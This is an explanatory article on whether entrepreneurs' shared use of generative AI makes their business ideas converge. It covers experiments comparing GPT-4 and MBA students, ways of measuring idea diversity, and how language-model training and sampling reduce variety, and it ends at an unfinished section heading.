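# Does shared use of generative AI make entrepreneurs' ideas converge?

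## The question and the steps it involves

Generative AI models are trained on large amounts of existing material to produce new text, images or code on request. The most widely used are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many founders have asked such models for business ideas, often using the same few models and similar prompts. Researchers in management and economics have therefore begun to ask whether the ideas of founders who have never met are becoming more alike, a change they call convergence or homogenisation. This matters because new firms are one of the main ways untried products reach buyers, and fewer ideas are tested when many founders pursue the same one.

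### A hundred founders and one chatbot

Suppose a hundred founders each ask a chatbot for a product to sell to college students. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, fifty MBA students at an American university had proposed physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of those ideas at random. They then gave the same brief to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and collected 100 ideas. For another 100, they also showed the model six well-rated ideas from a different group of students. About twenty college-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into a purchase probability. The students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% with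 the plain brief and 49.3% with the examples. GPT-4 produced thirty-five of the forty best-rated ideas.

So a founder who wants a better idea would do well to ask AI, at least if what people say they would buy is a fair guide to demand. But when everyone asks, the ideas tend to be more alike. In a later test, the same researchers generated each idea in a fresh session of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which is roughly how a hundred strangers would use it. They turned each idea into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists) and scored each set by the average distance between its ideas. The students' ideas scored 0.773, while those from separate sessions scored 0.452, the lowest of any method in the study. When GPT-4o wrote its ideas in lists of a hundred, the score was 0.679. This is probably because the earlier items on a list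 steer the model away from repeating them, and a separate session has no earlier items.

The case combines two experiments on different models, and researchers, not founders, typed the prompts. Several other models from 2024 and early 2025 also came much closer to the students' score when they wrote long lists. But duplicates do appear when real people chat with the model. Meincke and two co-authors reanalysed an experiment in which participants had to invent a toy from a fan and a brick. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, against 100% of the ideas from people who worked without it. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from the Mack Institute, the research centre where the authors work. The task was narrower than a founder's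 because it fixed the materials in advance, but the unaided group worked under the same limits and produced no duplicates.

### Novelty, distinctiveness, diversity and collective novelty

Terwiesch and colleagues define an idea as a match between a need and a proposed way of meeting it. One of their students' ideas was a high-heeled shoe with a heel that folds down, for people who want to dress up and also walk home in comfort. A need's solution space is all the products and services that could meet it.

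The novelty of an idea is how far it departs from what existed before it. Terwiesch and colleagues measured it by asking raters how new each product seemed compared with others they had seen. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the students' ideas averaged 40.6%, while GPT-4's averaged 36.7% when it was given only the brief and 36.1% when it was also given examples. This gap is real but small, and one could not infer the large gap in variety from it.

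Distinctiveness is how far an idea lies from the others in a stated comparison group. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, for example, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) compare each new product with those that appeared on the same website on the same day. An idea can be novel without being distinctive, or distinctive without being novel. Toy shops may never have sold a Build-a-Breeze Castle, so the idea could be quite novel, but nine people had it at once. If one founder proposes a plain umbrella and ninety-nine others propose desk organisers, the umbrella is distinctive but not novel.

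The diversity of a set of ideas is how widely they are spread. Two products in the college study were an adjustable stand for books and an adjustable riser for laptops. Both use a stand to address awkward posture, so they lie close together. A third product, a strap that attaches a large water bottle to a backpack, lies far from both. A set of all three is more diverse than one in which another stand replaces the strap, even if that stand is the best of all these products.

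Collective novelty is the total of new ideas that all founders together add. It depends on how many people produce ideas, how many each produces, and how diverse the ideas are, since a hundred near-copies of a new product add little more than one. Diversity can therefore fall while collective novelty rises. *One Tool, One Taste?*, a 2026 study of AI-built software, cites an example from an online art platform, where creators who used AI contributed more novel work in total because they made more work, even as the average piece became less novel. Much of the literature does not distinguish diversity from collective novelty. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, warned of a loss of "collective novelty" after an experiment with short stories, but they measured how similar the stories were to one another, which is diversity.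 Their experiment also held the number of writers fixed, whereas the number of founders in a market can change.

### One founder's range and the spread between founders

The results above look contradictory only if the question is whether AI makes people more creative, which combines two comparisons. Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026) separate them in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, a review of 112 articles. The within-person comparison sets the ideas a founder has with a model against the ideas the same founder would have had alone. The between-person comparison sets one founder's ideas against everyone else's. Lu and colleagues argue that a model can widen the range of ideas open to each entrepreneur while making different entrepreneurs' ideas more alike.

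In an invented example, a hundred founders can each think of three ideas unaided, with no overlap, so the group has 300. A chatbot then offers all of them the same twenty suggestions. Each founder now has twenty-three ideas to choose from, and the group's pool has grown to 320. The range of ideas narrows only when founders choose which to pursue. If the shared suggestions look better than their own ideas, as they often will, judging by the purchase ratings, the hundred founders may end up pursuing twenty ideas or fewer. Each has chosen sensibly, and none can see from their own position that the group has lost variety. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

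Lu and colleagues have reason to hedge their claim with "may", since much of their evidence on similarity between people comes from stories, digital pictures and brainstorming tasks. The effect could be weaker among founders because, unlike experimental subjects, they know particular trades and customers, have money at stake, and have a motive to avoid rivals.

### How a language model arrives at an idea

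Developers build a language model in two main stages. First, they train it to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. This training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters to bring its predictions closer to the words that actually follow (Kusetogullari, Kusetogullari and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI in Entrepreneurship*). In the second stage, people compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust it further to make the kinds of answer people prefer more likely.

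The finished model still works one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be a piece of a word). Given a prompt, meaning the instruction and other material that the user supplies, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a complete idea is thus a product:

P(idea | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × …

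A setting called temperature controls how random each word choice is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, and near 0 the software picks the most likely word almost every time. Terwiesch and colleagues ran GPT-4 at 0.7, the default in May 2023.

Two founders who type the same prompt will therefore seldom get the same sentences, but the model draws both answers from the same set of probabilities. Meincke explains that repeated sessions yield few distinct ideas because "they all come from the same underlying distribution." The amount of repetition depends on the shape of that distribution. If a model gave equal probability to a thousand product ideas, a hundred founders would receive about 95 different ones. If five ideas had a probability of 10% each, and 500 others shared the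 remaining half equally, about fifty of the founders would receive one of the same five, and the group would have only about 53 different ideas. Real models can be lopsided in this way. Terwiesch and colleagues found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, suggested a disproportionate number of desk organisers. A fresh session normally contains no record of what the model has told other people, so the hundredth founder is as likely as the first to be offered a desk organiser.

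### How many founders ask

Overlap of this kind matters only if many founders use the models. The best-known figures come from Gusto, an American company that sells payroll software to small firms. In its *2025 New Business Formation Report* (2025), 47% of businesses started in 2024 used generative AI, up from 21% a year earlier. Gusto emailed business owners who were its customers and weighted the 1,011 responses to match the mix of industries among new American businesses. The weighting doesn't correct for other differences between Gusto's customers and new businesses in general, and the sample largely leaves out founders who gave up before they needed payroll software.

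The figure is also weak evidence about ideas, because marketing was by far the most common use among businesses that used generative AI in 2024, at 71%. The next year's survey, *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026), reports that 60% of 1,051 founders used AI to help launch their business in 2025, and that three-quarters of those used it to develop business ideas. This implies that about 45% of new founders developed ideas with AI. The 60% and the earlier 47% don't show a trend, because the 60% covers help with the launch and the 47% covers any use of generative AI in the business. The share that used AI in regular operations in 2025 was 44%.

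Only 3% of the founders in the 2026 report said they would probably not have started without AI, while half said it made the process much faster or cheaper. Most of them, then, used AI in a process they would have gone through anyway, which leaves room for their own knowledge to shape the result.

### From the model to the stock of new ideas

Similar suggestions do not by themselves produce similar companies. A chain of steps lies in between, and convergence can grow or shrink at each.

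The process begins with the model. Lu and colleagues point out that developers train many models on overlapping text, so a founder who switches supplier may not avoid the shared material. The evidence on this is mixed. Terwiesch and colleagues combined ideas from four suppliers' models and got a set about as diverse as the students', whereas *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that spreading users across suppliers did not restore the lost variety. The next step is the prompt. Founders who describe the same market in the same general terms make their ideas more alike, while a founder who includes an unusual customer's complaint may get a different answer. The shared inputs to different founders' ideas are therefore the model, its training data, the prompts and the market information.

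The founder then chooses, edits or rejects the model's suggestions. In the writing experiments of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people moved further from the model's first suggestions as the exchange went on, and recovered much of the lost diversity, but not all of it. Those participants were not building companies. A founder must next turn the idea into a product, and may use a model again to do so. In vibe coding, the user describes software in plain language and the model writes the code. The model uses its defaults for anything the user leaves unspecified, so products based on two different ideas can look and work alike. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examines this trade-off between individual creativity and collective diversity.

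Products become public at launch, so researchers can compare them in large numbers. Two studies of Product Hunt, a website where makers present new digital products, reached conflicting results. Cheng and Gao, as summarised by Lu and colleagues, found that the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release. Kim and colleagues found more distinctive combinations of product features, especially from people who launched alone.

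The diversity of launches as a whole depends on how many founders use the same tools and how many launches there are. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) isolates the first factor. As a larger share of a population worked with the same AI agent, individual pieces improved but the pieces as a whole became less diverse. Cheaper entry pushes toward more diversity, because it brings in founders and products that would not otherwise have appeared.

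The process then repeats. Today's products become examples for the next founders and, in time, training text for the next models, which could compound any narrowing of ideas. But a crowded market gives founders a reason to leave it. If a chatbot suggests a desk organiser and the founder sees ninety already on sale, they may ask for another idea.

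## How the distinctiveness of ideas is measured

To find out whether ideas converge at any of these steps, researchers need to measure how similar two ideas are. A person can easily judge one pair, but a hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, which would take each rater almost fourteen hours at ten seconds a pair. Most studies therefore use software to compare ideas. They differ in what the software compares and how they combine the results, and two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same products.

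### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Researchers usually start by using a program called an embedding model to convert each idea's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, a study of new digital products, Cao and Bhatia (2025) converted each product's tagline and description into 2,560 numbers.

Such a list works like the coordinates of a point, and one can picture it as an arrow from zero to that point. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. For embeddings a = (a₁, a₂, …) and b = (b₁, b₂, …):

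cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + …. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose three ideas, A, B and C, had the two-number embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). Each vector has a length of 5, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 25. A and B score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, which makes them near-copies. A and C score 15 / 25 = 0.60, and B and C score 20 / 25 = 0.80.

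*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) illustrates the scores with pairs of product ideas for college students. A battery-powered coffee mug and a desk lamp with a study timer score 0.36, though they share little beyond their intended buyers. Two travel sewing kits with different names score 0.82. In a pool of 100 ideas from MBA students, the average pair scored 0.243.

### Averages, nearest neighbours and cut-offs

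The simplest score for a whole set is the mean similarity over all pairs, which is 0.79 for A, B and C. Many studies instead report the mean distance, usually one minus the similarity, which here is 0.21.

Mean similarity across all pairs of ideas can miss copying. If each of 100 ideas has exactly one identical copy in the set, and all other pairs score 0.20, only 50 of the 4,950 pairs are identical. The mean is then 0.21, barely higher than it would be with no copies, even though no founder's idea is unique.

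Similarity to the nearest neighbour is each idea's highest score with any other idea, so it would reveal the twins. In the twin example every idea scores 1. In the smaller example A and B both score 0.96, and C scores 0.80. The two measures can also differ widely in real data. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, the typical website scored 49 out of 100 against its nearest neighbour, while the average pair scored 23. The nearest-neighbour score is more useful to a founder worried about a direct rival, while a measure of spread is needed to tell how much of the solution space a group of founders has explored.

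Researchers may also report the share of ideas whose nearest neighbour scores below a cut-off. One of the three ideas, C, counts as distinctive with a cut-off of 0.90, but none does with 0.75. Meincke and colleagues chose their cut-off by testing. They treated two ideas as identical if they scored 0.8 or more, and counted a new idea as unique if it scored below 0.8 against every earlier one.

They then used the rate of repeats to estimate how many unique ideas GPT-4 could supply. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking fish, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in the next catch. With a basic prompt, the estimate for college products was about 3,700 ideas. The figure is for that prompt and GPT-4, not for all possible products, and it would change with a different cut-off for what counts as a repeat.

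### The chance that two founders have the same idea

Where ideas fall into clear types, one can do without embeddings and work out how often people will match. Suppose a model offers the first idea with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. The chance that two founders both receive the first idea is p₁ × p₁. Adding up over all the ideas gives the chance that the two founders receive the same one:

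matching probability = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

With 1,000 equally likely ideas, the chance that two founders have the same idea is 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.1%. Suppose instead that ten of the ideas have a 5% probability each and the other 990 share the remaining half equally. The chance of a match is then about 2.5%, nearly all of it from the ten popular ideas (10 × 0.05²), since the other 990 add only about 0.03%. Among 100 founders, who form 4,950 pairs, this raises the expected number of matching pairs from about 5 to about 125, while the expected number of different ideas falls from about 95 to about 59. The change therefore looks much smaller when measured by the number of different ideas than by the number of matching pairs.

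The effective number of ideas is 1 divided by the matching probability. It is the number of equally likely ideas that would produce the same matching probability. The effective number is 1,000 in the even case and about 40 in the lopsided one. Economists apply the same sum of squares to firms' market shares to measure how concentrated an industry is.

The calculation assumes that both founders draw from the same probabilities. If one used a model that gave equally high probabilities to a different ten ideas, the chance of a match would be only about 0.08%. Using different suppliers can therefore greatly reduce matching, but only if their models tend to produce different ideas.

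### The Vendi score

Calculating a matching probability requires deciding which ideas count as the same. An adjustable book stand and an adjustable laptop riser could count as one idea or two, and this choice affects the result. *The Vendi Score* (2022), by Friedman and Dieng, introduced a measure that uses similarity scores directly, without sorting ideas into categories. It is the effective number of dissimilar items in a set, so ten completely unrelated ideas score 10, ten identical ideas score 1, and ten partly similar ideas score in between.

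The original Vendi score is calculated from a table of every idea's similarity to every idea, itself included, with each entry divided by the number of ideas. The table's eigenvalues show how much of the set lies along each independent direction. They add up to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread.

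A variant called the order-2 score instead takes the inverse of the sum of their squares, just as the effective number does with probabilities. It can be calculated more simply as 1 divided by the average squared similarity in the full table. For A, B and C, the table contains three 1s and each pairwise score twice, so the average is (3 + 2 × (0.96² + 0.60² + 0.80²)) / 9 = 0.76. The score is about 1.3, so the three ideas are roughly as diverse as 1.3 unrelated ones. The original version gives about 1.5. If every pair scored either 1 or 0, the order-2 score would exactly equal the effective number of ideas.

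The order of the score matters more than this small difference suggests. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores, in which low orders give more weight to rare items and an infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. If founders began to launch more unusual, one-off ideas and also more copies of a few popular ones, a low-order score could rise while a high-order score fell.

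Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of diversity on collections of 10,000 items each, whose true ranking by diversity they knew. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were from one another. On sentences from Wikipedia, mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did worse than several alternatives. The best was graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network. Its average correlation with the true ranking was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. No measure responded to just one of the three properties, so a change in score doesn't show which property changed.

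The test is a reason to be careful with conclusions that rest on mean distance alone, although it used encyclopaedia sentences rather than product pitches and covered only the order of the collections, not the size of the gaps between them. The finding that AI ideas are less diverse seems safe from this problem, because Terwiesch and colleagues also applied several measures to data from three other creativity studies and got the same result in each.

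### Tag rarity

Studies of product launches can use labels instead of text. Products on Product Hunt carry category labels, or tags, such as Finance or E-commerce, and one product can have several. Kim and colleagues scored each product by how unusual its combination of tags was among that day's launches:

tag rarity = −log(number of products launched that day with the same combination)

The number includes the product itself, so a product whose combination no other product shares that day scores −log 1 = 0, the highest possible value. If two products share a combination, each scores −0.69, and if ten share one, each scores −2.30.

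The measure uses only a product's tags, so it can rise while the products grow more alike. Suppose one pair of products launched on the same day in 2021 and another pair launched on the same day in 2024, and no other launches on those days used the same combinations of tags.

| Launched | Description | Tags | Tag rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A task list that sorts a nurse's jobs by ward | Productivity | −0.69 |
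| 2021 | A timer that tells a cook when to start each dish | Productivity | −0.69 |
| 2024 | An AI assistant that turns your meeting notes into clear next steps | Productivity, Meetings | 0 |
| 2024 | An AI assistant that turns your lecture notes into clear next steps | Productivity, Education | 0 |

Tag rarity has risen to its maximum. But the 2021 descriptions have almost nothing in common, while the 2024 descriptions differ by one word, so their cosine similarity would be much higher. Both results are correct. The 2024 tags differ because the products serve different needs (meetings or lectures), and the descriptions are similar because the products serve those needs in the same way. This is one reason Kim and colleagues could find more distinctive launches on a website where a different kind of study found fewer.

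Tags also have weaknesses. Cao and Bhatia rejected Product Hunt's categories for their study as too coarse and uneven, since Productivity alone covered 20% of all launches. Tagging habits can also change. A hundred tags allow 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so if makers began adding one more tag to each product, many combinations would become rarer even if the products stayed the same.

### What can distort a comparison

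An embedding reflects how a description is written as well as what it proposes. When founders ask a chatbot to polish their pitches, the pitches may pick up the same rhythm and stock phrases, which can raise similarity scores even if the products are as different as before. Rewriting all the ideas in one style, as Terwiesch and colleagues did when they had AI rephrase the students' ideas, removes the differences in style. Similarity scores can also be too low, since two founders can pitch the same product in quite different words.

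The embedding model can matter as much as the formula. Su and colleagues encoded the same Wikipedia sentences with several models. With one, mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of categories and the evenness of their sizes. With a second, it detected both reasonably well, and with a third, it detected the number of categories poorly but evenness well. A model designed to capture writing style could not detect differences in meaning at all.

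Part of the trouble is cosine similarity itself. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that the scores are arbitrary for some simple linear models, because training does not determine them uniquely or because they depend on a technical setting. In the example above, doubling the second number of every embedding would change A to (3, 8) and lower its similarity to C from 0.60 to 0.35, though neither idea had changed. The proof covers only simple models, but Steck and colleagues argue that the same concern applies to larger ones.

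*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple test of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model. Cao and Bhatia compared several models by how well each placed products that Product Hunt lists as alternatives close together. This is good evidence that their embeddings capture which products compete, which is what a founder would want to know.

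Some measures of distinctiveness depend on how many ideas are compared. If a model offers 1,000 equally likely ideas, any two founders have a 0.1% chance of getting the same one, however many founders there are. But the chance that a given founder has at least one exact match is about 9% in a group of 100 and 63% in a group of 1,000. Nearest-neighbour similarity therefore tends to rise as a market grows, even if founders find ideas in the same way. Tag rarity falls for the same reason, because more launches per day mean more products with any given combination of tags. Comparing random samples of equal size can correct for this, but it is the wrong correction for questions about collective novelty, where the number of ideas matters. Terwiesch and colleagues found that as a pool of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, it covered more of the idea space and came close to the coverage of the students'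 ideas.

Distinctiveness also depends on the comparison group. Tag rarity compares a product only with others launched the same day, so a desk organiser could be the only one on a quiet Sunday but have five rivals on Tuesday. *Measuring founding strategy* describes a much wider comparison that measures a startup's distance from all other startups and established firms at the time of its founding. A product could easily stand out on the first measure and not on the second. Cheap AI tools could also change the group. If they bring in thousands of similar weekend projects, average similarity rises even if AI doesn't change the ideas of founders who would have launched anyway.

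When the cut-off for distinctiveness is fixed in an earlier period, a small rise in similarity can cause a large fall in the share of ideas counted as distinctive. Suppose that before ChatGPT the similarity of each launch to its nearest neighbour followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that a researcher counted the least similar quarter as distinctive. If every score then rose by 0.03 and the cut-off stayed the same, the share of distinctive launches would fall from 25% to 16.5%. A fall like the one Cheng and Gao reported on Product Hunt, from 25% to 16%, therefore need not mean that launches have become much more alike.

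Fixed categories cause a related problem. Cao and Bhatia grouped more than 60,000 products launched between 2019 and mid-2022 into 310 segments, then assigned later launches to the nearest one. This let them compare segments before and after AI coding tools spread. But anyone who used the same segments to track diversity would miss new kinds of product, because each would be filed under the closest old kind.

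### What human ratings of novelty add

Comparing new ideas with one another cannot show whether any of them is new to buyers, since a hundred very different ideas could all be on sale already. Human raters can help because they know something about existing products. For example, the small gap in rated novelty between the students' ideas and GPT-4's is evidence that the model was not mostly repeating existing products.

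Ratings cannot replace the other measures, because a person who sees one idea at a time cannot notice convergence. Nine raters who each saw one of the nine Build-a-Breeze Castles might all have called it highly original. Raters also don't always agree on novelty. Terwiesch and colleagues cite one study in which judges found solutions for a circular economy less novel when people had used AI, and another in which AI's packaging ideas scored higher on novelty than those of professionals. The results are hard to compare because the second study relied on a single expert and the tasks were different.

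Raters also respond to how an idea is written. Meincke and colleagues warn that sentence structure and length can influence judgements of similarity, and Su and colleagues make the same point about writing quality. The fluency of an AI-written pitch could therefore affect a rater's judgement as well as an embedding model's output.

Automatic similarity scores need to be checked against human judgements, because nobody knows in general whether buyers would notice a rise in mean similarity from 0.25 to 0.30. *One Tool, One Taste?* notes that its scores describe similarity between embeddings, not a percentage that a viewer would perceive, and that the comparison with human judgements is still to come. Having people rate a few hundred pairs, drawn from across the range of scores, would be enough to show at what score two products begin to look like the same idea.

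## Why one model gives many people similar ideas

Ideas bunch together partly because of how developers train a language model and partly because of how the software picks words when someone uses it. Similarity scores can measure this bunching but can't identify its causes.

### How familiar ideas become likely answers

A model first learns to predict existing text, so ideas that appear often in that text become likely answers. Suppose the text includes lists of gifts for students, of which 300 mention a desk organiser and 3 mention a strap for carrying large water bottles. A model that predicts such lists well will give the organiser about a hundred times the probability of the strap.

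A model that reproduced the frequencies in human writing exactly would give a hundred founders ideas about as varied as those of a hundred writers picked at random. Its ideas would be more alike than people's only if it departed from those frequencies, and the later stages of training cause it to do so.

Developers next train the model to imitate example answers to users' requests, which teaches it to reply as one helpful assistant. The student who proposed the water-bottle strap to Terwiesch and colleagues drew on their own experience. The pitch mentions gym-goers whose bottles don't fit a backpack's side pouch, and a busy person who wants both hands free. A model could in principle imitate that student in one session and a different student in the next, but a model trained to reply as one assistant is less likely to do so unless the prompt calls for it.

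### What preference training changes

In preference training, the stage that uses people's comparisons of the model's answers, developers often build a reward model, a separate program that scores any new answer by how much people would probably like it. They then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result of this trade-off has a simple form:

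new probability of an idea = old probability × e^(score / β) ÷ a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how heavily the developers penalise change. Suppose ten ideas each have a 10% probability, and β is 0.5. If the reward model gives one idea a score of 1 and the others 0, the favoured idea's probability rises to 45% and each of the others falls to 6%. The chance that two founders receive the same idea rises from 10% to 24%. Real training only approximates this formula, but the example shows how a modest difference in score can make an idea come up much more often.

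Training a language model towards the answers a reward model scores highly would be reasonable if the scores reflected real differences in quality. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this by gathering 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The scores of six leading reward models correlated noticeably less with the average human rating among answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when the items differ little. Still, if a reward model scores two equally good ideas differently, training will push the language model towards one of them for no good reason. This effect of training is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues measured only the scores.

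*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing saved copies of two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. The average embedding distance between their replies to the same prompts fell from 0.252 after the models had learned from example answers to 0.172 after preference training, and then to 0.164 after a final stage that rewards checkably correct answers. Measures of shared sentences and shared wording also showed the replies becoming more similar. So preference training can make different models' answers more alike. However, the study compares only two models, both from the Allen Institute for AI, and they may share more data and methods than rivals' models do.

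Training's effect on variety within one model is less uniform. Qiu and colleagues cite Karouzos and colleagues (2026), who found that diversity collapses at different stages depending on the training data and the order of the steps. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who showed that overall diversity can fall without reducing diversity among the good answers. Some of the ideas that training removes may therefore be ones no founder would want.

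### What temperature can and cannot undo

Raising the temperature restores some of the lost variety. If a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%.

Raising the temperature also makes unsuitable words more likely. A model chooses from tens of thousands of words, and few of them fit at any given point. If each word had a 1% chance of being a misfit, a 60-word pitch would contain at least one misfit about 45% of the time. Terwiesch and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 often made the output unstable.

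Temperature also adds randomness to every word choice, but a few words usually determine what the product is. Once a pitch has introduced a desk organiser, the remaining random choices mostly affect details such as whether it is made of bamboo or plastic. Two founders can therefore receive quite different sentences about the same product.

Raising the temperature therefore produced only a limited gain in variety. When Terwiesch and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1, the average distance between its product ideas rose from 0.618 to 0.679, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the students' 0.773. The distance at 0 was probably that high because the model wrote its ideas in lists. Founders who used separate sessions at a temperature of 0 would all get nearly the same first idea. Most founders can't change the temperature anyway, because consumer chatbots generally don't offer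 the setting.

Jiang and colleagues also tried raising the temperature to 2 and using min-p sampling, which discards any word whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely word's. Even so, 81% of response pairs scored above 0.7 in cosine similarity and 61% above 0.8. They concluded that better sampling is only part of the solution and that training should preserve diversity by default. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that min-p was a poor test. They had reanalysed the human ratings collected by min-p's own inventors and found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. The failure of one weak method is little evidence that others would fail, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changes to the prompt did raise measured diversity.

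### GPT-4 against the students

The college-products experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues shows in the most detail what such a model offers a founder. GPT-4 supplied half of the ideas but 35 of the 40 best-rated, so its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10%. It led at every level of quality, and its lead was largest among the best-rated fifth.

Most of that lead does not appear to come from better writing. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style and showed the original and rewritten versions to a new panel, with no rater seeing both versions of one idea. The average purchase probability rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 2.3 points. GPT-4's own ideas had led by 6 to 9 points. MBA students are probably better than most people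 at pitching, so rewriting might help other founders more.

GPT-4's ideas were rated only slightly less novel than the students', but they were much less diverse. Pairs of student ideas had an average cosine similarity of 0.221, compared with 0.414 for GPT-4 with the plain brief and 0.428 when the prompt also included examples of good ideas.

Writing style could also have inflated this gap. The students wrote in the first person, asked rhetorical questions and used slang, while GPT-4 wrote in much the same tone each time. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas as product listings, keeping each close to its original length. This left 80% of the diversity gap for GPT-4's ideas from the plain brief and 90% for its ideas from the brief with examples, so most of the gap reflects differences in the products themselves.

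The further a student's idea lay from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to say they would buy it, so the students' wider range did not consist mainly of strong ideas that GPT-4 had missed. Students and GPT-4 also produced the same number of ideas that were above average in both purchase intent and novelty. GPT-4 dominated the ideas that people would buy but found familiar, while the students dominated those that people found novel but would not buy. A founder who adopts the kind of idea the model commonly suggests is therefore usually following demand, at least as people state it in a survey. But founders as a group then explore fewer unusual ideas, among which a rare success might lie.

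To see whether the gap was specific to their brief, Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier studies. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) collected business ideas for a circular economy, in which firms reuse materials, and gathered unmet needs and solutions separately. Hubert and colleagues (2024) asked 151 American adults to list the consequences of imagined events. Stevenson and colleagues (2022) asked 42 Dutch students for alternative uses of objects. The table shows the average similarity between ideas. Where a study used several prompts, the AI column gives the range.

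| Study | Task | AI model | People's ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terwiesch and colleagues | Products for college students | GPT-4 | 0.221 | 0.414 to 0.428 |
| Boussioux and colleagues | Needs in a circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 |
| Boussioux and colleagues | Solutions for a circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 |
| Hubert and colleagues | Consequences of imagined events | GPT-4 | 0.112 | 0.270 |
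| Stevenson and colleagues | Alternative uses of objects | GPT-3 | 0.172 | 0.190 |

AI ideas were more alike in every row. The pooled average gap across the five datasets was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). The rows are not directly comparable, because a narrow task makes everyone's ideas more alike. But of the three earlier studies, the circular-economy contest is the closest to a founder's work, and its gaps were among the largest.

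### Newer models

GPT-3 and the original GPT-4 are now several generations old, so these gaps are best treated as historical. Terwiesch and colleagues ran the college brief on eight other models, the latest from February 2025. Each model wrote 2,000 ideas in batches of 100, and the researchers scored a random 100 of them. The original GPT-4 had scored 0.585 for average distance, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756 and Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 0.752, close to the students' 0.773. DeepSeek V3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o scored between 0.679 and 0.700. One of the newest models, o3-mini, scored lowest at 0.495, so a founder can't assume that a later release will give more varied ideas.

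Those scores describe long lists, so the 0.452 that GPT-4o scored with one idea per session is a better guide for founders working in separate sessions. More recent studies of separate answers suggest that repetition has persisted. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics, with 50 answers per model and topic. Pairs of answers from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.805.

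Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite) from 2024 to 2026. They collected at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 everyday open-ended prompts and compared the answers on 25 measures of content and form. The variety within a model changed significantly on 22 of the measures, falling on 17. So on most measures, a person who asks the same model twice is more likely to get similar answers than they were two years ago. The models were fairly small, and the prompts were not business briefs. None of these newer comparisons ran the college brief on a model from 2026, so the size of the gap between today's strongest models and the students is unknown.

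### Whether another company's model helps

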